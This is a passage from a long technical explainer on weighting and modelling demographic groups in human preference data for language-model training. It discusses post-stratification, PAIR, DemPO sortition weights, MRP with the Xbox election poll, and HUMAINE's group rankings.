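Developers can't use a one-parameter model to determine which weights are safe for a language model, but An and colleagues also found that sampling worked better in regression, classification and reinforcement learning experiments. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that poorly calibrated weights can destabilise training. Sampling seems the better default when a few raters have very large weights, but it doesn't recover the precision lost to uneven weights, because it repeats the same few people's judgments.

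### Weights that fade during training

Weights may also stop mattering if training goes on long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats some of the image experiments and reaches the same conclusion.

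When a model is too simple to fit every example, weights influence which ones it gets wrong. A large network can eventually fit them all, which leaves no mistakes for the weights to shift. Copying or oversampling examples doesn't avoid the problem, at least in the linear models that inspired the experiments, where the final boundary between classes depends only on where the examples lie. In the experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but the strength of that effect then depends on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the population.

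How much this matters for preference data probably depends on how the developer collected them. If hundreds of raters judge the same pair of responses and disagree, no model can match all their choices, so the weights still affect the result. In PRISM, the raters wrote their own prompts, so most pairs have a single judge, and a large model could in principle memorise every rater's choices, whatever their weights. Few developers train on preferences for close to 1,000 passes, but the risk is a reason to stop early and to check that changing the weights changes the model.

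Loss weights can affect language models. In a pretraining experiment on 30 billion tokens, *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) compares two runs that differed only in how they weighted the loss on general and mathematical text. The model trained with a rule that adjusted the weights during training scored 12 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, than the model trained with equal weights.

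### Dividing by each rater's number of comparisons

Raters usually judge many pairs, and some judge far more than others. As the earlier example with 100 and 300 comparisons per rater showed, putting a person's weight on every comparison can leave younger people with 18% of the influence instead of 40%. The developer should divide each rater's weight $w_i$ by that rater's number of comparisons $N_i$. The training loss is then

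$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\ell_{ij}\right)$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on rater $i$'s comparison $j$. The inner bracket is one rater's average loss, so every rater starts with the same total influence, and the weights then adjust it. The developer can get the same result by sampling in two steps, choosing a rater with a chance proportional to $w_i$ and then one of that rater's comparisons at random.

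Weighting the comparisons so that each age group has the right total doesn't balance the influence of raters within a group. Suppose that 70 of the 700 younger raters are enthusiasts who make 500 comparisons each, while the other 630 make 20 each. The enthusiasts then supply 74% of the younger raters' comparisons, despite being only 10% of the people. By Kish's formula, the 700 raters are equivalent to about 128 raters with equal influence. The enthusiasts may well also prefer different answers from the others, which would add a bias that the age weights can't remove.

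Dividing has a cost, since a rater's average over 5 comparisons is noisier than an average over 200. But the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose raters' true rates of choosing blunt answers average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 points. As an estimate of the average rate, one rater's record has a variance of about

$$0.04 + \frac{0.21}{N_i}$$

The first term is disagreement between people, which more comparisons from the same person can't reduce. The variance is 0.082 with 5 comparisons and 0.041 with 200, so a rater with 200 comparisons provides about twice as much information as one with 5. That rater would have 40 times as much influence if each rater's weight weren't divided by their number of comparisons.

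The adjustment doesn't always change the result much. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* measured how inconsistently people score near-identical exchanges, averaging over people instead of pairs changed each category's figure by less than one point. But the adjustment takes little effort, and the developer can't know in advance whether prolific raters resemble everyone else.

Dividing by $N_i$ equalises people but not topics or conversations. If older people ask more about politics, giving them more weight also gives political prompts more weight. The developer can avoid this by assigning everyone the same prompts, or can at least check how the weights change the mix of topics. Messages can also produce different numbers of pairs. A rater who gives four answers to a message four different scores produces six pairs, while a rater who scores two answers produces one pair. To make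 each message count equally, the developer needs to divide its weight among its pairs.

### PAIR's experiment with copied labels

The clearest test of copying is in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, by Eckman, Ma and colleagues. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a constant, rounds them and copies each label accordingly. The experiment used judgments of single texts, not comparisons between responses.

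Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 English tweets, each labelled by 15 people for offensive language and hate speech. They drew 12 of the labels for each tweet and used the share of "offensive" labels, $p$, as the tweet's true rate. They simulated a population with two equally common types of people. Type A calls a tweet offensive with probability $p - \beta$ and type B with probability $p + \beta$, both limited to the range 0 to 1. They varied $\beta$, the strength of the bias, from 5 to 30 percentage points and built four datasets for each value.

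| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Expected share of "offensive" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | $p$ |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | $p - \beta/3$ |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | $p - \beta/2$ |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each copied once | $p$ |

The expected shares can be calculated from the mix of types for any tweet that doesn't reach the floor or ceiling. At the largest bias, the 6-to-3 dataset understates offensiveness by 10 points and the 9-to-3 dataset by 15. To correct the 6-to-3 imbalance, PAIR computes weights of 0.50/0.67 = 0.75 for type A and 0.50/0.33 = 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives exactly 1 and 2. Each tweet in the adjusted dataset has 12 labels, but by Kish's formula they are only as informative as 8 independent ones.

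Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500. They trained it five times on each dataset and averaged the results. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability for a tweet and the tweet's true rate. With the two unbalanced datasets, the gap was larger than with representative data and grew with $\beta$. With the adjusted data, the gap was close to that for representative data at every level of bias.

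The F1 score barely differed between datasets. F1 measures how well a classifier's yes-or-no answers find offensive tweets without flagging others. A tweet that 75% of people find offensive would still be classed as offensive if the figure were 65%, so a 10-point shift changes the answer only for tweets near the cutoff. A developer who checked only F1 would have seen no reason to weight the labels. But preference training uses the size of a majority as well as its direction, so the calibration result is more relevant.

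The results for hate speech were unstable. PAIR improved neither calibration nor F1, and for biases of 10 to 20 points, every other dataset produced better calibration than the representative one. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the design of the simulation and the rarity of the hate speech label, which people had applied in only 17% of cases.

The simulation's floor at 0 probably contributed. Suppose that nobody called a tweet hateful, so $p$ is 0, and $\beta$ is 20 points. Type A people can't go below 0, but type B people call it hateful 20% of the time. The expected rate is then 10% in the representative dataset and 5% in the 9-to-3 dataset, but calibration is still measured against 0, so the less representative data scores better. The floor doesn't explain why the adjusted data also did better than the representative data, since the two have the same expected rates. That difference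 may be noise, because there are so few positive labels.

Eckman and colleagues repeated the analysis on tweets that divided people fairly evenly ($p$ between 40% and 60%), where the floor and ceiling no longer mattered. PAIR again restored calibration for offensive language, and hate speech showed signs of improvement on both measures. The choice of raters also matters most for these tweets, though only 267 qualified for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

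PAIR therefore works as intended when its assumptions hold, and the simulation guaranteed that they did. Eckman and colleagues knew everyone's type, the type fully determined the bias, and the three type B labels were a random draw from all type B people. The experiment shows that a language model can learn from weights applied by copying labels, but it doesn't show whether age or education would work as well as a known type.

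### Weights from a lottery over panels

Sana and colleagues test weighting on real preference data in the sortition study described earlier, which used a panel of PRISM raters. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), borrows the procedure that organisers use to select citizens' assemblies. The procedure first identifies panels that meet demographic quotas, then sets up a lottery among them. The lottery makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. People with the same recorded traits get the same chance.

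Sana and colleagues used this lottery to train two models. One learned only from the members of a single panel of 145 people. The other learned from all 1,394 raters, with each person weighted by their chance $\pi_i$ of being on a panel. In both cases, they divided by $N_i$.

These weights are easy to misread. In ordinary survey sampling, a respondent's weight is the *inverse* of their chance of selection, so someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance stands for 1,000 people. DemPO uses the chance itself, because the lottery happens after people have joined the pool and favours those the pool lacks. In the example pool, a balanced panel of 100 needs 40 younger and 60 older people. A younger rater's chance of a place is 40/700, or 5.7%, and an older rater's is 60/300, or 20%. The ratio is 3.5, the same as between the post-stratification weights. With panels of $k$ people and $n_g$ raters in each group,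 the chance is

$$\pi_g = \frac{k P_g}{n_g}$$

which is always proportional to $P_g/p_g$. Inverting these chances would make the imbalance worse, raising younger raters' influence from 70% to 89%.

With seven traits, DemPO's weights only approximate survey weights, since the quotas allow some leeway and cover one trait at a time. Because a rater's chance of being selected can't exceed 1, no rater's weight can be more than about 9.6 times the average.

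The weighted pool is equivalent to the average panel. If $L_i$ is rater $i$'s average loss, one panel's loss is the sum of its members' $L_i$ divided by $k$. Over many draws, each rater appears in a fraction $\pi_i$ of the panels, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

This is exactly the loss of the weighted version, since the chances add up to $k$.

### DemPO's results

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained some models on the whole pool without demographic weights and others on preferences from the 230 people in PRISM's own balanced US subset. All the models started from base versions, which are pretrained but not trained as chatbots.

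The test used the 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had produced for *Collective Constitutional AI*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, or 3,000 in total. It then ranked all five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. The last three columns of the table show how many of the other four models each model beat, on average.

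| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |
| Whole pool, no demographic weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Whole pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |

The order was the same at all three sizes. Among the 8B models, the weighted version beat the model trained on the whole pool 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4), and the panel version beat it 61.8% of the time (60.2 to 63.4). The panel version also beat the US subset 57.6% of the time. Weighting's advantage over the unweighted pool doubled from 0.04 at 1B to 0.08 at 8B. However, the 8B model comes from an earlier Llama release than the smaller ones, so size isn't the only difference.

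Sana and colleagues conclude that representative data move models closer to the public's values. The small gain from weighting is compatible with that. The much larger gain from the panel is harder to attribute to representation, because the weighted pool represents the same population as the average panel. If representation were the main cause, the two versions should have performed about equally well, so something else about the panel probably helped.

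Repetition is one possible explanation. All the models trained for the same number of steps, equal to two passes through the whole pool. The panel supplied only a tenth of the comparisons, so its model saw each one about 20 times. That model's parameters also moved further from their starting point. To test whether this movement mattered, Sana and colleagues cut the panel model's training from 3,538 steps to 2,200, so that its parameters moved about as far as those of the models trained on the whole pool. The models' ranking didn't change, and the panel model's score fell only from 2.46 to 2.44. The larger parameter movement is therefore an unlikely explanation, but repetition remains possible because the shortened run still used each comparison about 12 times.

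The panel may also have done well by chance. Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, and their confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, so the intervals don't reflect how much the result would vary with another panel or another training run. A different 145 people who met the same quotas might have produced a noticeably better or worse result.

The panel's membership is another reason for caution, since only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study. A Briton and an American of the same age, education and religion may want different things from a chatbot. Yet the panel beat the US subset, whose members were all recruited in the United States. Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery covered scarce groups better. Another possible explanation is that test scores depend more on general quality than on agreement with the US public.

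Separately, the weighted version's 52.0% may not reflect demographic weighting alone. Sana and colleagues describe dividing by $N_i$ for the panel and the weighted pool, but list the ordinary version only as "unweighted" training on all pairs. If that version didn't divide by $N_i$, some or all of the two-point gain could come from reducing the influence of prolific raters. Training a model on the whole pool with the division but without demographic weights would show how much.

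PRISM's scores add noise to all of these comparisons. Sana and colleagues counted any difference in score as a preference, even 71 versus 70. Some PRISM raters scored near-identical exchanges inconsistently, so many of these small gaps probably don't reflect real preferences.

The judge, GPT-5.2, was consistent across its five rankings of the same answers (average rank correlation 0.78), and the position of an answer had little effect. It slightly favoured longer answers, which won 53.7% of comparisons. For length alone to produce the 52.0% result, the weighted model's answers would have to be the longer ones about 77% of the time, which seems unlikely. But consistency doesn't show that GPT-5.2 ranks answers as the US public would, and nobody asked a representative group of people which answers they preferred.

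### When it pays to discard raters

Choosing a panel is an extreme form of weighting in which most raters get a weight of zero. Theoretical results generally support keeping those raters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses classifiers in which only the final layer is retrained, and compares giving a rare class more weight with discarding examples of the common class until the classes are equal in size. When the model has many parameters relative to the data, discarding examples produces much higher error in both classes than weighting does, and the gap widens as the classes become more unequal in size. The two methods perform equally well only when data are plentiful.

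DemPO's panel used only 10% of the comparisons and still performed better. This doesn't strictly contradict the theory, which concerns classes of examples and not groups of raters, but the contrast is another sign that the panel benefited from something besides balance.

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the version of the study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a second preference dataset and tests other panel sizes and ways of turning the chances into weights. It concludes that the correction is useful but "dataset-dependent". The panel gives the strongest result on PRISM, while weighting is more competitive when selecting a panel would discard much higher-quality data.

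This conclusion is more cautious than the original study's, and more plausible. A panel removes people for their demographic traits, so it is partly luck whether the comparisons it loses were careful or careless. Keeping everyone and weighting them seems the safer default. A developer who prefers a panel should train on several panels, and on random groups of the same size, to find out how much of any improvement comes from the quotas.

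### Raters recruited through their contacts

Demographic weights can miss biases that come from how raters found the work. People may hear about it from friends, colleagues or an online community, which favours those with many connections. Suppose half the population has 2 contacts who might pass on an invitation and half has 20. If the chance of joining is proportional to the number of contacts, well-connected people make up 91% of the pool. If 70% of them prefer the blunt answer but only 30% of the others do, support for it is 66% in the pool, compared with 50% in the population. Weighting by age wouldn't help if young and old people were equally well connected.

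In this simple case, the developer can weight each rater by the inverse of their number of contacts, which restores the 50% figure. The inverse is right here, unlike in DemPO, because the number of contacts determines a person's chance of entering the pool. In real networks, connected people tend to resemble each other, so ten raters from one community provide less information than ten strangers.

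*Graph-Preference Learning*, also from ICML, applies this idea to language models. The method uses social, institutional, geographic or platform ties between raters to adjust the weight of each person's feedback in the preference model. In tests on simulated networks and language-model preference data, it recovered the target population's preferences more accurately than standard methods and reduced performance gaps between language groups.

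The main obstacle is obtaining the network data. Few preference datasets record who invited whom, and asking raters to name their contacts raises privacy concerns. A developer could more easily ask how each person heard about the work and roughly how many people they know who do it. Even complete network data would correct only for selection related to those ties, because two people with the same connections can still differ in their willingness to rate chatbots.

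### How weighting can move errors between groups

Weighting can also improve one group's results at another's expense. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, demonstrated this in simulations. They tested a common fairness method that Kamiran and Calders designed, which differs from survey weighting in an important way. Its weights depend on each person's outcome as well as their group:

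$$w = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

The aim is to make group and outcome unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of the population, and an illness affects 13.5% of the minority and 10% of everyone else. The overall rate is 10.7%. Ill members of the minority get a weight of 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, and healthy members get 1.03. A model trained with these weights underestimates how common the illness is in the minority.

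Ionescu and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of this case, each with 10,000 people. A logistic regression missed 30.7% of the minority's cases without weights and 36.8% with them, or about 82 more cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the increase in the minority's miss rate. When the group with more illness was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2 points, because the overall rate was already close to its own. The minority's miss rate also rose with five other types of model, and the increases across all six ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it would not have revealed the problem.

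Survey weights wouldn't cause this harm. They give everyone in a group the same weight whatever their answer, so the rate of illness within each group stays the same. A model that is given each person's group can still learn the correct rate for each group.

A standard reward model, however, has no input for who will read an answer, so it has to learn one compromise for everyone. In the original example, 70% of younger raters and 30% of older ones prefer the blunt answer. The table shows how far the reward model's prediction is from each group's true figure.

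| Training data | Predicted support for the blunt answer | Error for younger people | Error for older people | Average error in the target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 58% | 12 points | 28 points | 21.6 points |
| Weighted to all adults | 46% | 24 points | 16 points | 19.2 points |

Weighting reduces the average error by 2.4 points but doubles the error for younger people. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, since they are a minority of the target population and had too much influence before. But the developer should be aware of it when deciding to weight, especially as later training can amplify a narrow majority. To measure the effect on each group, the developer can set aside some raters from each group before training, then compare how well reward models trained with and without weights predict their choices. All of these raters' comparisons should be kept out of training,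 because a model predicts a person's choices better when it has already learned from their other choices.

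## Modelling each group's preferences before weighting

A large weight gives a scarce group its proper influence, but that influence then rests on very few people's answers. Political scientists often use another method, multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) traces to work by the statistician Andrew Gelman in 1997. The analyst first uses a statistical model to estimate the average answer in every cell, including cells with few or no raters, and then averages the estimates by population share:

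$$\hat\mu = \sum_c P_c\,\hat\mu_c$$

If $\hat\mu_c$ is the average answer of the raters in cell $c$, this is ordinary post-stratification. MRP replaces that average with an estimate that also draws on similar cells.

### A cell with four raters

Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters, only four of whom are older people without a degree.

| | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
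|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 500 | 300 | 196 | 4 |
| Share of target population | 10% | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| Prefer the blunt answer | 70% | 60% | 50% | 75% (3 of 4) |

Post-stratification estimates support for the blunt answer at 64%. Each of the four scarce raters gets a weight of 87.5, which cuts the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 32. If one of the three scarce raters who chose the blunt answer had chosen the tactful one, the estimate would have been 55%.

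The other cells suggest a lower figure for older non-graduates. Among young people, support is 10 points lower among those without a degree than among those with one. If the gap is the same among older people, support among older non-graduates should be about 40%.

MRP combines this prediction with the four actual answers. Let $\tau$ be the typical distance (the standard deviation) between a cell's true support and such a prediction. With $n$ raters in the cell, the best share to give to their own average is

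$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer, here about 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24. If $\tau$ is 10 points, four raters get a share of one-seventh, and the estimate for their cell is 75/7 + 40 × 6/7, or 45%. With 196 raters, the share would be 89%. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and they say that small cells "borrow strength" from similar ones.

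| Method | Support among older non-graduates | Support in the target population | Effect of one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's own average | 75% | 64% | 8.75 points |
| Merging the two older cells | 50.5% | 55% | 0.3 points |
| Partial pooling | 45% | 53% | 1.25 points |

If $\tau$ is 10 points, the four raters' average is typically off from their group's true support by about 24 points, and the partially pooled estimate is off by about 9. The prediction alone would be off by 10, so the four raters improve the estimate very little. Partial pooling also does badly when a small group is unusual. If 75% of older non-graduates prefer the blunt answer, the estimate for them is 30 points too low.

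Real applications have many more than four cells and estimate $\tau$ from the data. They usually work with a logistic regression such as

$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + a^{\text{age}}_{g(i)} + a^{\text{education}}_{g(i)} + \dots\big), \qquad a^{\text{age}}_g \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{\text{age}})$$

Here $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $g(i)$ is the group that rater $i$ belongs to on each trait. The normal distribution pulls the adjustments for small groups towards zero, and the data determine its spread. Analysts can also specify in the regression which groups are alike. *PoSSUM* (2025), which uses language models to infer the opinions of social media users, links neighbouring age bands and neighbouring income bands, so that data from one band inform the estimates for the bands next to it.

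### The Xbox election poll

The classic demonstration of MRP is a poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election, described in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015). Xbox users could answer a few questions each day during the last 45 days of the campaign, and 345,858 people completed 750,148 interviews. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

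On their first visit, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These traits have 176,256 combinations. The sample included about 24,000 women, so at least 70% of the combinations for women had no respondents, which made ordinary post-stratification impossible.

Wang and colleagues fitted two regressions of the kind above, one for whether a person supported either major candidate and one for whether that candidate was Obama. The regressions had an adjustment for each trait but none for particular combinations. The estimate for an older woman in Ohio therefore drew on the responses of older people, women and Ohioans, even if no older woman in Ohio had answered. They took the cell sizes from the 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, which recorded party and past vote and were available before the 2012 election.

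The day before the election, the adjusted estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result, in which Obama won 52% of the two-party vote. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points. For women aged 65 and over, very few of whom were on Xbox, Wang and colleagues estimated Obama's support at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

Raking also did fairly well. In *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues raked the same answers to match the 2008 electorate on demographics, party and past vote. This removed the false Romney landslide, although the raked estimates seemed to overstate Obama's support throughout the campaign. The Xbox poll's accuracy therefore came only partly from MRP, and also depended on a huge sample and well-chosen traits to adjust on.

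Past vote mattered because Obama's and Romney's supporters weren't always equally willing to answer. Most polls showed Obama losing ground after the first debate. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) also found a six-point drop over four days in the Xbox data when they adjusted only for demographics and state. When they added party, ideology and 2008 vote, the drop shrank to between two and three points. Democrats had become less likely to take part, even compared with Republicans of the same age, sex, race, education and state.

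Repeat interviews supported this explanation. Gelman and colleagues estimated that, among people who answered in the weeks before and after the debate, only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2% switched the other way. Over the whole 45 days, leaving out the political traits changed Obama's average support by only about one point. Including them mainly removed false swings, which matters if a developer collects preferences in batches and compares them over time.

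A developer would need a trait that predicts which responses people prefer as accurately as their past vote predicts how they will vote in an election. One candidate is the choices raters make on a few standard pairs of responses when they join. The population totals for those choices would come from a probability sample.

Most rater pools are also far smaller than the Xbox sample. Gelman and colleagues analysed responses from over 5,000 women and thought such large skews would be difficult to correct with a sample of about 1,000 people. Election pollsters can also check their estimates against the election result, but there is no equivalent check on which chatbot response is better. In a follow-up on the 2016 election, Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017) report in *Non-Representative Surveys* that forecasts from a single non-representative poll were at least as accurate as averages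 of conventional public polls.

### HUMAINE's scores for each group

Prolific's HUMAINE applies a similar method to chatbots. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 participants in the US and UK to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or a tie on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, trust and safety, and overall preference. The study collected 119,890 judgments from about 24,000 comparisons, five for each comparison.

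Petrova and colleagues recruited from 22 strata. The strata in each country were three age bands, four ethnic groups, and political affiliations, with three affiliations in the US and five in the UK. The strata overlap, so a young Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Combining the traits gives 96 cells, and 28 models form 378 pairs, so there was on average less than one comparison for each pair in each cell. The team therefore needed a statistical model to estimate what each group preferred.

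For a given rater, the score of model $i$ is

$$s_i = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's baseline score and each $u_i$ is an adjustment for the rater's group. The adjustments for each trait average zero across its groups, and partial pooling keeps them small unless the data support larger ones. Dividing by $\sqrt3$ keeps three adjustments together on about the same scale as one. If $\eta$ is the first model's lead over the second, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are

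$$\frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With a lead of 0.2 and $\nu$ of 0.2, the first model wins 55% of the time, ties 9% and loses 37%.

The final step averages the adjustments with population shares $w$:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt3}\sum_{\text{traits}}\ \sum_{g} w_g\,u_{i,g}$$

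Petrova and colleagues describe all the shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political shares must come from another source. They then calculated each model's expected points against the 27 others, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28.

The models' ranking depended on who was judging, especially on their age. The table shows the average distance between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank.

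| Trait | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Older people also declared more ties overall (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group). Shifts in rank of this size are consistent with Prolific's later finding that demographics explain about 1% of how individuals judge, because many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same scores.

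Age had the largest effect on rankings, but weighting by age probably changes the overall leaderboard very little. HUMAINE's three age bands contain about 30%, 32% and 38% of US adults, close to the equal shares the baseline already uses. If a model's adjustments were 0.3 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle one and −0.3 for the oldest, weighting would lower its score by only about 0.024. The separate rankings for each age group are more informative than the weighted average.

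### Combinations of traits that HUMAINE misses

HUMAINE's adjustments are additive, so being over 55 changes a model's score by the same amount for Democrats and Republicans. A model might appeal to younger Democrats and older Republicans and put off older Democrats and younger Republicans to the same degree. If the four groups were the same size, the age and politics adjustments would both be zero, and HUMAINE would show no disagreement.

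HUMAINE's population weights are also margins, which, as with raking, are enough if the traits' effects are additive. In the example with four raters, suppose the developer knows only that 40% of the population is young and 35% has a degree. The share that is both could be anywhere from 0% to 35%. If support among older non-graduates is 40%, as the additive model predicts, the population estimate is 51.5% whatever that share is. With the partially pooled 45%, the estimate ranges from 52.75% to 54.5%, and with the raw 75%, it ranges from about 60% to 72.5%. So adding combinations of traits to HUMAINE's scores would also require population shares for those combinations.

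These ranges are an example of a general method in *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) for finding the lowest and highest estimates that the known margins allow. In an application to Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to separate regions with high support from those with low support. A developer who lacks joint population figures could report such a range instead of guessing how the traits combine.

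Petrova and colleagues checked for interactions using the share of ties in each combination of groups. Interactions accounted for between 7% (age and politics in the US) and 50% (politics and ethnicity in the UK) of the variation between combinations. But no US combination differed from the additive prediction by more than 2 points. The largest UK difference was 8.5 points, though some UK cells were small, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, for example. The check covered only how often people declared ties, so interactions could have a larger or smaller effect on which model they prefer.

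Petrova and colleagues left interactions out partly because 47% of the three-way combinations had fewer than 100 observations, so including them risked fitting noise. However, partial pooling is designed to handle small cells. They acknowledge that their scores may miss some real patterns, and they suggest adding two-way combinations with suitable limits on their size.

### From a leaderboard to a reward model

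HUMAINE estimates scores for 28 fixed models, each of which many people judged. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it can't keep a table of adjustments. It would need to predict them from the text:

$$r_g(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + \sum_{\text{traits}} u_{g}(x,y)$$

Here $r_0$ is a shared score, and a penalty during training would keep each group's adjustment $u_g$ small unless the comparisons supported a larger one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) offers a possible design, which learns features that everyone shares and represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of them. A developer could learn one set of coefficients per group instead of per person and shrink small groups' coefficients towards the average.

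The data would have to include raters' traits. People from different groups would also need to judge the same pairs, because otherwise, as in PRISM, a difference between age groups could reflect the topics that raters chose. The developer should also keep individual answers instead of one majority label per group. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) notes that a single label hides disagreement within the group.

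To represent people equally, the developer should then average the groups' probabilities of choosing a response rather than their scores. Averaging scores, as HUMAINE does, gives more influence to groups with lopsided preferences. Suppose that 40% of the population gives response A a score lead of 3 over response B, and the other 60% gives it a lead of −1.6. The average lead is 0.24, which implies that 56% prefer A. But the two groups choose A 95% and 17% of the time, so only 48% of the population prefers it. An ordinary reward model could then train on 48% as its target for that pair.

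As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a reward model for chatbot responses that partially pools estimates across demographic groups and then averages them by population share, though several projects have built parts of one.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) applies partial pooling to individual raters in PRISM. A reward model scores each response, and a straight-line formula for each rater converts that score to the rater's own scale. Shrinking these formulas towards the average cut the error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, while separate formulas without pooling cut it by 7.0%. Because a straight line with a positive slope keeps scores in the same order, averaging these formulas wouldn't change how the responses rank, even with census weights. Of the six traits Raj tested, including age and education, only gender had a clear relationship with the formulas, and it explained 1.8% of the variation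 in raters' baselines.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) estimates each person's reward from 20 comparisons and penalizes extreme estimates. Its annotators were simulated, so the paper doesn't test whether the method would recover real groups' preferences.

The most encouraging evidence comes from judgments of offensive text. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict individual raters' labels, with and without the raters' demographics. Demographics didn't improve predictions for individuals. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had judged a text, demographics and explicit reasoning about them reduced the mean squared error from 0.120 to 0.075. Averaging largely cancels individual quirks but preserves differences between groups. The predicted share was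 still typically off by about 27 percentage points, and the averages covered each dataset's raters, not a census population.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses population figures together with opinions simulated by language models. The method generates several perspectives for each demographic group in a country, predicts survey answers from them, and combines the groups. Giving every group equal weight matched real surveys slightly better than weighting by population. Population weighting is still sound in principle, since correct group opinions combined in the correct proportions would give the correct total. But the simulated opinions were less accurate for the larger groups, and Wu and colleagues calculated each group's share of the population by multiplying the shares for its individual traits, as if the traits were unrelated.

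### Choosing between group models and direct weights

Direct weighting is much simpler than modelling each group's preferences. The developer needs no theory of how age or education affects preferences, can use an ordinary reward model, and can apply the same weights to every prompt. When there are only a few cells and each is large, MRP and post-stratification give almost the same answer, so modelling the groups adds work for little benefit.

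MRP has a clear advantage when important cells contain only a few raters. It can also include more traits, which makes it more plausible that raters resemble other people in their cell. But it still depends on that assumption, so it can't correct the bias if all the older raters are unusually keen on technology.

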